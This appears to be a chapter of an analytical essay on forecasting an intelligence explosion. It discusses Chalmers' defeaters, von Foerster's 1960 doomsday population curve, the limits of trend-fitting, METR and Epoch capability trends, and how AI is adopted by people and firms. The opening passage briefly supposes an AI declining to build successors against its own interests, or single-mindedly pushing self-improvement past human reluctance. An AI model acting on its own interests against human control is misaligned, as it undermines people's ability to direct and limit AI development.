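Chalmers divided defeaters, the obstacles that could prevent an intelligence explosion, into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters include disasters, such as a world war, and shortages of resources. Most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of energy or something else they need, and Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion could too. He wasn't convinced that this would happen soon, because known sources of energy might suffice for many generations of machines, and intelligent machines might find ways to exploit more. He thought similar reasoning applied to money and social resources. Max More's example of a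 superintelligence that needs funds and partners is also a situational defeater.

Motivational defeaters consist of disinclination and active prevention. As machines more intelligent than humans came closer, most people might decide that they didn't want them. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they realised that a successor would not serve their interests. Active prevention means stopping those who do want to continue, by legal, financial or military means. Chalmers doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely, but still concluded that lack of motivation was a more likely obstacle to a singularity than lack of ability.

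One objection is that a single machine that strongly wanted to create more intelligent machines would be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance. Chalmers accepted that this might be true if such a machine came first. If others of similar ability already existed, they might be able to control it. Reluctance alone therefore works only if nearly everyone shares it, while active prevention can work against a determined minority if the people enforcing it are strong enough and act in time.

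Unlike the other obstacles, prevention would be deliberate and could target the laboratories. A legal limit on AI research would affect it immediately, whereas slow hospitals and cautious customers affect it only through revenue. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. The proposal's sponsors believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can postpone it until the world is ready. The AI Futures Project had previously argued against Narayanan and Kapoor that ordinary friction would do little to slow the laboratories. A delay with an end date is also less demanding than the indefinite prevention that Chalmers doubted, although every laboratory capable of running the loop would still have to comply.

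## Whether a curve fitted to the past can predict acceleration

Anything that slows or speeds up AI progress will eventually appear as a bend in the trend line. Before then, the data can look the same for years whether or not a bend is coming.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Suppose a quantity N starts at 1 and grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, which multiplies it by about 1.65 annually. With no limit, it follows an exponential. With a ceiling K, growth weakens as N uses up the available room, and N follows an S-curve:

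(1/N)·dN/dt = 0.5 × (1 − N/K)

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 55 | 54 | 52 |
| 12 | 403 | 388 | 288 |
| 16 | 2,981 | 2,297 | 749 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 6,878 | 957 |

In year 8 the exponential is at 55 and the lower S-curve is at 52. Few historical series are accurate to within 5%, so a forecaster with eight years of data has no good reason to prefer either curve, even though the exponential will be four times as high as the S-curve by year 16.

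A rough estimate of the ceiling helps more than better early data. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the levelling-off by only 4.6 years, because the quantity is growing so fast by then. Someone who knew the ceiling only to within a factor of ten could therefore date the slowdown fairly well, but that estimate has to come from evidence outside the series.

A slowdown also appears in the growth rate before it appears in the level. In year 12, the lower S-curve grows by a larger amount than in any earlier year, but its growth rate has already fallen from 50% to 36%. In practice, random variation makes growth rates hard to measure over short periods, so forecasters often dismiss the first signs of a slowdown as noise.

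Kurzweil accepts that every technology has a ceiling, but he argues that progress continues because a new S-curve follows each old one. Data on the present curve can't show whether the next one will arrive in time. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that experts who disagree about AI's long-run future disagree mainly about how technology develops through history, and only partly about AI itself. One would expect this if the same early data fit several futures.

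### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The most thoroughly tested curve of this kind comes from the paper that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in *Science* in November 1960. They began with the ordinary S-curve, which describes fruit flies in a milk bottle well because crowding makes the flies compete. People, they argued, can talk to one another and form coalitions, so a larger population may deal with nature more effectively than a smaller one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population:

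(1/N)·dN/dt = a₀·N^(1/k)

The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K now stands for a constant and no longer for a ceiling, and population becomes infinite at the date t₀. They fitted the three constants to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve typically differed from the 24 population estimates by about 7%, and the date it predicted had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his coauthors chose Friday 13 November 2026, his birthday. The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years.

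In the table, the middle columns are calculated from the formula.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Growth per year on the formula | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 1.9% | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 2.5% | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 3.6% | 6.0 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 6.2% | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 37 | 20% | 8.0 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 114% | 8.3 |

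World population stayed slightly above the formula's prediction for about three decades and fell behind it only in the 1990s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article for *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". For a while, the formula was also more accurate than the specialists. Demographers' projections were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the economist Javier Birchenall, whose retrospective essay is described in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

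The growth rate had peaked thirty years earlier. Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate* puts the peak at 2.3% in 1963, well above the 1.6% that the formula gave for that year. To stay on the curve, growth then had to reach 2.7% by 1990, but it fell and is now below 1%. The slowdown didn't show in the population level for a generation because the fast growth of the 1960s had put population so far ahead of the curve.

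Population growth fell because people had fewer children. Women had five on average until 1965 and now have fewer than 2.5. Our World in Data gives three main reasons: women gained more education and paid work, fewer children died, and raising a child became more expensive as child labour declined. These social changes slowed growth before humanity ran out of food or space, the limits people were arguing about in 1960.

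The fit couldn't account for this brake because it used only population totals, which don't separate births from deaths. Suppose a country has 40 births a year for every 1,000 people, and deaths fall from 38 to 10. Growth rises from 0.2% to 3% a year, though the birth rate hasn't changed. A curve fitted to the totals would show acceleration and project more of it. But deaths can't fall below zero, so growth can never exceed 4% unless the birth rate rises. The demographer Dean Spears says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that the actual population boom came mainly from such a fall in early deaths. The same fall later helped slow growth, because parents had fewer children once they could expect them to survive.

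Spears says that population specialists already understood this in 1960, and several wrote angry letters to *Science*. They were right about the long run, but for the next twenty years the curve was more accurate than their colleagues' projections, which were too low. After that, the curve failed completely.

### What the good fit concealed

Von Foerster and his co-authors pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That was about right in years, since they were extending nearly two thousand years of observations by 68. But it was far too low for population, which by their formula had doubled about five times since the time of Christ and would double infinitely many times by 2026.

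They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Most of that improvement came from Napoleon living closer to the date, so it doesn't show that successive forecasts were closing in on a real event. Charlemagne lived more than 1,200 years before 2026 and Napoleon a little over 200, so the error shrank only from about a quarter of the remaining time to about a seventh.

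The margin of five and a half years applied only if the formula was correct. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, says that a doomsday around 2100 fits the old data reasonably well if k is raised to 1.17. If that curve passes through the true population of 1960, it gives about 6.3 billion people in 2026, fewer than the actual population. The original formula gives similar populations for the past, but more than thirty times as many people at the start of 2026.

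Population also did not grow in the same way throughout the two thousand years. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Birchenall makes a similar point with an imaginary forecaster in 200 BC, who extends the growth that followed the invention of farming and expects today's population by the year 1000. Using a long series does little to make a forecast reliable if the early part of the series followed different rules.

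Forecasts based on births and deaths have needed correcting too. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) gave an 80% chance that world population would peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The correction came from new information about fertility and moved the expected peak by decades, but the error in the 1960 curve was much larger.

Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, reads the 1960 paper as showing that the population trend had to end, because it would otherwise reach infinity by a certain date. Roodman's curve for world output also reaches infinity at a finite date, so it can be read the same way. His exponent B, which measures how strongly size speeds up growth, is 0.55, compared with about 1 for von Foerster's population curve. Such a fit is good evidence that growth is self-reinforcing, and hence that a change is coming, but it doesn't identify what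 will change.

### Choosing what to plot

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Alexander Chislenko remarked that people pay most attention to quantities that are just about to peak. They watched population until its growth slowed, then energy use until that slowed too. Next they followed expansion into space, but they turned to computer memory and speed before it had time to slow. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A boy one metre tall at five would reach five metres before he turned seventeen.

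Forecasts from past trends are subject to a selection effect, because forecasters are drawn to quantities that have recently grown unusually fast, and such growth is often temporary. Fisher and Severini describe an early case from 1904, when the historian Henry Adams derived a "law of acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled. He later extended it to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Coal was a sensible measure of industrial power in 1904, but Adams could not have used it to predict the transistor.

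Computing has avoided the slowdown that Chislenko half expected, but not on every measure. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 ran at 5 million cycles a second and its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, doubling roughly every 2.8 years. On that trend, a processor would now run at roughly 900 billion cycles a second. The fastest desktop chips run at about 6 billion, because faster switching produced more heat than engineers could remove. Engineers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip instead. A forecast made in 2004 from clock speeds would have been far too high, although one based on transistors per chip would have held up well for another decade.

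More computing also doesn't necessarily mean more intelligence. Chislenko supposed that a computer in 1998 could model the mind of a small insect. He wrote that people would have "a lot of very fast insects" if computers gained a million times the memory and speed but design methods did not improve.

In his broadest charts, Kurzweil plots milestones rather than a single technology, from the origin of life to the personal computer. He shows how long ago each one happened and how soon the next one followed. On logarithmic axes the points lie near a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking towards the present. Some of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves. In 2002 Modis took lists of turning points from thirteen sources and treated the spacing between equally important milestones as a measure of the rate of change. He fitted both an exponential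 and an S-curve, and preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. In a 2006 review called "The Singularity Myth", he objected that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential that would never end.

Modis is right that an exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling, but his own forecast depends on the same lists of milestones, which have a worse defect. Choosing milestones is a matter of judgment, and people remember recent events in more detail, so they tend to name a few from the last century, a few from the last thousand years and a few from the last ten thousand. If someone picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and the chart will show acceleration whatever happened. A Roman historian who chose events the same way could have drawn the same chart, with the break in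 history falling in his own lifetime.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus asked what else would have to be true if a singularity were coming, so that his answer wouldn't depend on one chart. By "singularity" he meant a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth driven by computing and AI. Much depends on whether people can easily replace other goods and inputs with computing, because only then does cheap computing take over a growing part of the economy. Suppose computing is 5% of spending and its price falls tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution is 1.5, its share rises to about 14%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the share shrinks to 1.6%, and the economy's growth depends increasingly on everything that computing hasn't improved.

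Nordhaus derived several such tests and applied them mainly to American data. Most of the results were evidence against an approaching singularity. Productivity growth, for example, had not accelerated. Capital's share of income had risen, as the hypothesis requires, but so slowly that, if the trend continued, a singularity would be about a century or more away.

Data are less likely to pass these tests by accident than to fit a single curve, and the tests specify in advance what would count as evidence. But they would detect an explosion late, because Nordhaus measured economic effects, which can lag far behind invention. His data also end before language models became useful. His result is good evidence that computing had not begun to transform economic growth by the 2010s.

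### How forecasts of technology have fared

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how wrong such extrapolations usually are in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They collected cost data on 53 technologies and assumed that each cost falls at a steady average percentage rate, with a random shock every year that has lasting effects. They then put themselves in the position of forecasters at many past dates, extrapolated from a few years of data, and compared the results with what happened. In a simplified version that ignores a correction for short series and any correlation between shocks, the typical error τ years ahead, on a logarithmic scale, is

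s × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here s is the usual size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel each other out. The τ² term comes from a small error in the estimated trend, which repeats every year and eventually outweighs the effect of the shocks.

With shocks of about 20% and ten years of data, the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 after one year, 1.7 after five, 2.4 after ten and 4.7 after twenty. For a technology that doubles every two years, a factor of 4.7 puts the forecast date off by about four and a half years. That is respectable for a method that uses no engineering knowledge. But the model has a constant underlying rate, so it can't predict an acceleration, and its error margins don't include the chance that the rate changes. Data on past technologies also over-represent successes,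 because few people keep decades of prices for products that never improved.

People who use a forecast need to know its usual error, even when that error is small. Pielke recalls that in 1997 forecasters expected the Red River to crest at a record 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Residents felt safe because they had survived a crest of 48.8 feet in 1979. The river reached 54 feet and caused $2 billion in damage. The forecast was about 10% too low, which was no worse than usual, but nobody had explained the usual error to the town.

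Moore's law is one of the most successful extrapolations in computing, but its most important correction came from looking at causes. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he divided past progress into its causes, which included larger chips, finer lines and cleverer layouts. He judged that better layouts could add little more, and lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years. That rate lasted for about four decades, until Intel said in 2015 that its own pace had slowed to a doubling around every two and a half years. Chip companies also planned their research around the law, which helped it stay true.

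Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for his record to be assessed. In 2010 he reviewed 147 that he had made for 2009 and counted 127 as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge the predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book. They found roughly half of those for 2009 true and more than half of those for 2019 plainly false. Kurzweil did well on portable, wirelessly connected computers, but he wrongly predicted that people would create most text by speaking, which depended on habits as well as hardware.

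His curve for hardware has been more accurate than his predictions about how it would be used. On that curve, $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in late 2022 at about $1,600, performs around 8 × 10^13 ordinary calculations a second, or about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, which is some 400 times too few. But the curve passed through that level in late 2015, so the hardware was about seven years late. With the simpler arithmetic that AI systems often use, the delay is about four years. When a curve is this steep, a forecast of performance can be wrong by a factor of hundreds and still give a useful date.

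### Measuring acceleration in AI

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In January 2026 METR reported the horizon's doubling time over three periods with the same end date. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a horizon of 320 minutes, and the last column shows what that figure would be two years later under each trend.

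| Period | Doubling time | Horizon after two more years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | about 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 1,570 hours |

The longest window gives a horizon of less than two working weeks, and the shortest gives one of about nine months. The shorter doubling times in later windows could reflect super-exponential growth, or a single increase in pace followed by ordinary exponential growth at the new rate. Later estimates have moved back towards the middle row. In April the AI Futures Project estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, and in May the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time.

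The test is also running out of hard tasks. In May METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that figures above that are unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June measurements as not robust. Scores will level off near the test's upper limit even if the systems keep improving at the same rate. Above that limit, small changes in which tasks a system passes can also make the estimate jump, which may look like an explosion. The scores therefore can't currently show whether progress is still accelerating.

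The Epoch Capabilities Index is less exposed to this problem because it combines many tests, and Epoch AI can add harder ones. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then the rise has been steady. Epoch estimated it at about 15 points a year using data to December 2025. In September 2026, it estimated 14 points a year for the period since September 2024.

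Epoch's fit shows one increase in pace, in 2024, and no further one yet. Comparing only selected models suggests continuous acceleration. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, so the rate between successive models rose from roughly 9.5 to 11.5 to 16 points a year. But the first interval spans the 2024 change, and any single model may score a few points above or below the trend. Epoch's fit deserves more weight because it uses all the leading models.

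Steady growth in the index doesn't rule out faster real progress, because the size of a point is arbitrary. For example, if each extra point means that models can complete tasks 50% longer, a straight line in the index means exponential growth in task length. But if progress keeps accelerating, the line should eventually bend upward on any fixed scale of this kind, and two years have passed without a second bend.

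Critics of an intelligence explosion have made similar mistakes with charts. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that returns are diminishing because yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains in points must shrink near the top of the scale even if systems keep removing the same share of their errors each year. For example, going from 50% to 66.1% removes 32% of a system's errors, and going from 88% to 91.6% removes 30%.

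El Louadi also presents a straight line from 2012 to 2025 as evidence that AI progress has had no inflection point. He calculated the line from the growth of training compute, using a formula that converts compute into expected performance. The line had to be smooth because he combined steady growth with a smooth formula. It would look the same for a laboratory where AI systems had doubled the pace of research. Detecting the feedback loop requires separating the progress caused by AI systems from the progress caused by extra computers and staff, which is the purpose of the estimates of r.

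### Brakes and accelerators nobody has named

Von Foerster's forecast failed because of a change that his data didn't contain, and clock speeds stalled because of heat, which few charts of clock speed showed. If Benford is right that some resistance always appears, a forecaster should expect something to slow AI even if every obstacle identified so far proves weak. Kebande (2026), in *The End of AI Exponentiation*, lists obstacles including scarce human-written data, energy, cost and slow regulation. He doesn't estimate how much any of them has slowed progress, so his list can't show that growth is ending. It may also omit the most important obstacle, as a list written in 1960 would have done for population growth.

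The difficult part is deciding how much allowance to make for something unknown. One rule uses only the age of a trend. If a trend has lasted n years and nothing else is known, the chance that it lasts at least T more is

n ÷ (n + T)

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised a way to estimate how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. Suppose someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life, when it has run for n years. The fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will last at least T more years if that fraction is no more than n/(n + T), so the chance of this is also n/(n + T). METR's series has run for about seven years, so it has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of continuing for at least two more. A related rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats each past year as a success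 in a series of trials, gives 80%.

The answer depends heavily on which series the forecaster thinks is continuing.

| Trend | Age | Chance of two more years | Chance of ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index at its pace since April 2024 | 2.5 years | 56% | 20% |
| METR's time horizon since 2019 | 7 years | 78% | 41% |
| No intelligence explosion since Good's 1965 paper | 61 years | 97% | 86% |
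| Falling price of computing since 1900 | 126 years | 98% | 93% |
| Steady growth in American output per person since 1820 | 206 years | 99% | 95% |

The rule supports both an enthusiast who cites the price of computing and a sceptic who cites the steadiness of American growth. El Louadi in effect uses the middle row when he says that sixty years without self-improving machines should make people doubt that such machines are near. But for nearly all of those years, no machine could do useful AI research, so the loop could not start. If only the last two years count, the same rule gives a 17% chance that the next ten will pass without an explosion. That number isn't credible either, since two years is hardly any evidence.

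The rule would have done badly in 1960. It would have given a trend of 1,958 years a 97% chance of lasting until 2026, but the trend's growth rate turned down within five years. Counting only from 1700, when Yakovenko thinks hyperbolic growth began, would have reduced the chance to 79%. Chislenko's remark suggests a general reason to lower such estimates. People notice trends not at random moments but after a period of spectacular growth, which may be late in the trend's life.

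A trend can also end by speeding up, as economic growth did when farming and then industry began. Epoch's earlier trend ended in 2024, when the pace nearly doubled, and population growth outpaced von Foerster's curve in the 1960s before falling behind it. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says the fall in population growth cancelled a singularity, but adds that AI could restart the old feedback by turning money into researchers. Von Foerster's 1960 formula left out both the fall in fertility, which slowed growth, and machines that do research, which could speed it up.

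So the 22% chance that METR's trend ends within two years includes both slower and faster progress. The rule can't divide it between the two, and splitting it evenly would only be a guess. Evidence about causes can improve on that guess. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, they would need about 1,800 times as much computing after five years, so growth in that input will very likely slow. But AI systems are also doing a growing share of AI research. They did hardly any of it in the years the curve was fitted to, so a faster pace is more likely than the old data suggest.

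## How fast new technology is adopted, and how far people resist upgrading

Even if AI progress speeds up, most people will notice only when they or their employers start using the new systems. To find out how quickly that happens, researchers have to measure separately how many people use a technology, how much they use it and what they gain from it.

### How long earlier technologies took

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) is the classic study of adoption. Hybrid corn is grown from crossbred seed and yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. Griliches fitted S-curves to the share of corn land that American farmers planted with it. His data covered 132 districts in 31 states, and the curves fitted closely, according to *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020). Each curve has a starting date, a speed and a ceiling, and Griliches wanted to know why these differed so much from place to place.

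His main explanation was profit. Hybrids raised yields by much the same percentage everywhere, so farmers on good land gained more bushels per acre and switched sooner. In Iowa, the share of land planted with hybrids rose from 12% to 88% in about four years, while the slowest southern areas took about twice as long. In the dry west of Nebraska and Kansas, where hybrids often weren't profitable, the share levelled off at 30 to 60%.

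The South also started late because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and few good southern ones existed before the mid-1940s. An Alabama farmer who planted ordinary seed in 1940 was therefore not resisting hybrids. Griliches added in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that hardly any farmer planted all his land with hybrids the first time. He thought personality and education might explain which farmers in an area adopted hybrids first, but not why whole areas differed. He admitted that this was hard to prove, because poor corn land and poor people were usually in the same places.

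Edwin Mansfield used similar methods in 1961 to study twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. Stokey reports that the time for half of the large firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Firms moved faster when an innovation was more profitable and slower when it needed a larger investment. Tractors spread slowly between 1910 and 1960, which long puzzled economists. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri later attributed most of the delay to wages. Horses needed more labour than tractors, but labour was cheap until farm wages rose sharply in the late 1930s and during the Second World War.

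Across countries, the delays were much longer. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. This lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, not when most people there have it. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The table gives some of their average lags.

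| Technology | Starting date used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Adoption lags have clearly shortened, and Comin and Hobijn found that the shortening began long before computers. But the table exaggerates how much they have shortened. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell and electric cars from a prototype, but 4G from its first commercial service. Their figures for 4G also count everyone within range of a network, even people without a phone that can use it. And a technology that started in 2009 is too recent to have a lag of fifty years.

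*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries had been adopting technologies with less of a delay after rich ones, but falling further behind in how much they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

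In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the delayed benefits of computers with the slow electrification of factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor also cite. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. Later they gave each group of machines a motor, and finally each machine. They could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and repair one machine without stopping the others. But many owners' old factories still made money, and rebuilding them early would have wasted the money invested in them.

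Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David found that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of this increase. Other things changed in the 1920s too, so the share that motors caused is less certain.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major technology first has to spend time and money on training, data and new ways of working. Its measured productivity falls, then rises above the old level, roughly in the shape of a J.

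Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's work around AI, so output falls to 90 units a year. Then all 100 return to production and make 1.15 units each per year. The firm recovers its lost output sixteen months after they return, but a survey in the second year would have measured a 10% loss and none of the later gain.

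Part of the J-curve comes from how statisticians measure productivity. They usually don't count a redesigned way of working as part of the firm's output, so productivity looks too low while the firm is creating it. Later they count the extra output but not the earlier investment behind it, so productivity growth looks too high. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting such investments in computer hardware and software would raise the level of American productivity in 2017 by about 16%.

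The J-curve explains why a useful technology may show no benefit at first. But early losses are not evidence that gains will follow, because a technology that never produces gains also starts with losses.

### How many people and firms use AI

Individuals have taken up AI very quickly. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2025, 800 million in October and more than 900 million in February 2026. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers took about three years to reach 20%.

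Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American firms were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* reports rates of 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and about 14% among shops.

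These figures aren't comparable with earlier ones, because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks whether they use it in any business function. According to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, the rate under the old question rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The first rate under the new question was 17.3%. Most of that jump came from firms that used AI for tasks such as advertising or accounts, which the old wording had left out.

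Estimates of AI adoption depend as much on how researchers count firms as on what they ask. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Surveys that reach more large firms, or firms with an interest in AI, give much higher rates. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 89% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. Of the respondents who gave their organisation's size, more than a third worked at organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue.

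### How much they use it

Most people who use ChatGPT still use it lightly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists, reports that 700 million people sent about 18 billion messages a week, an average of about 26 each. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work.

Executives spend little time using AI. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it.

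Few firms have made AI central to their work. Goldman Sachs surveyed former participants in its training programme for small American businesses in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These owners had chosen to take a business course, so they may be keener on new tools than most.

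In McKinsey's survey, more of the larger organisations are expanding their use of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own) beyond trials. The share doing so rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but stayed at 22% among smaller organisations.

### What they gain from it

Tinkoff and colleagues report that 37% of respondents credited AI with some increase in their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as a year earlier, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. In the survey of executives that @IT describes, 89% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

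Both results could be true. AI may save someone an hour on a report without helping the firm sell more, or colleagues may lose that hour checking the report. McKinsey also found that the 6% of respondents reporting the largest gains tended to work at organisations that had redesigned their work around AI, as the J-curve would predict. But well-run organisations may be better at both redesigning work and making money, so the redesign may not have caused the gains.

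Software companies provide better evidence because they record nearly everything their programmers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) the company accepted from each engineer every month.

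The company reached the target, but only in the tenth month. The announcement had little effect. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and with practice they submitted twice their original number after roughly nine months. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record, which removes lasting differences in skill, but the exact effect of AI is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

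The gains were largest in code projects begun since 2022, while older ones barely benefited. This resembles David's account of factories, where new buildings suited electric motors better than old ones. Reviewing also became a bottleneck. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and more and more of them approved changes without comment. The company didn't have to reverse or repair more changes than before, so the lighter checking had caused no visible harm by the end of the study. The company was an unusually favourable place to try AI because it didn't limit how much developers could use the tools.

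In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happened after developers wrote more code. They followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

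| Measure | Output after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Lines of code are a poor measure of work, because AI can write long programs where short ones would do. But the gains keep shrinking at the later stages too. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two had equal weight at some stage and human effort stayed the same, even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

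The study also covered four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. This may be partly because people have limited time for apps, which better programming can't increase. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may be an important omission because 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had built software with coding agents instead of buying it.

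### Do people refuse upgrades?

People who have already adopted a technology may still put off the next version, even when it is free. Microsoft released Windows 11 as a free upgrade in October 2021. According to the web-traffic firm Statcounter, it did not overtake Windows 10 until July 2025, three months before Microsoft ended normal support for the older system. That November, a Dell executive estimated that about 500 million computers could run Windows 11 but had not switched, and that another 500 million were too old to run it, so their owners would have had to buy new machines.

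Microsoft couldn't easily force people to leave Windows 10, but it could make staying more expensive. It offered businesses security updates for $61 per computer in the first year, with the price doubling in each of the next two years. Many people evidently thought Windows 11 offered too little benefit to be worth upgrading, even for free.

Americans are also keeping their smartphones longer. CNBC reported in 2025 that they kept one for 29 months on average, up from about 22 in 2016. In the simple model of upgrades, the best interval is proportional to the square root of the ratio of switching cost to the pace of improvement, so this increase would mean that the ratio had risen by about 74%. Phones became more expensive and lasted longer, and each new model added less. This is evidence that people delay upgrading when improvements are small relative to their cost, but not that they resist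 more when progress is fast.

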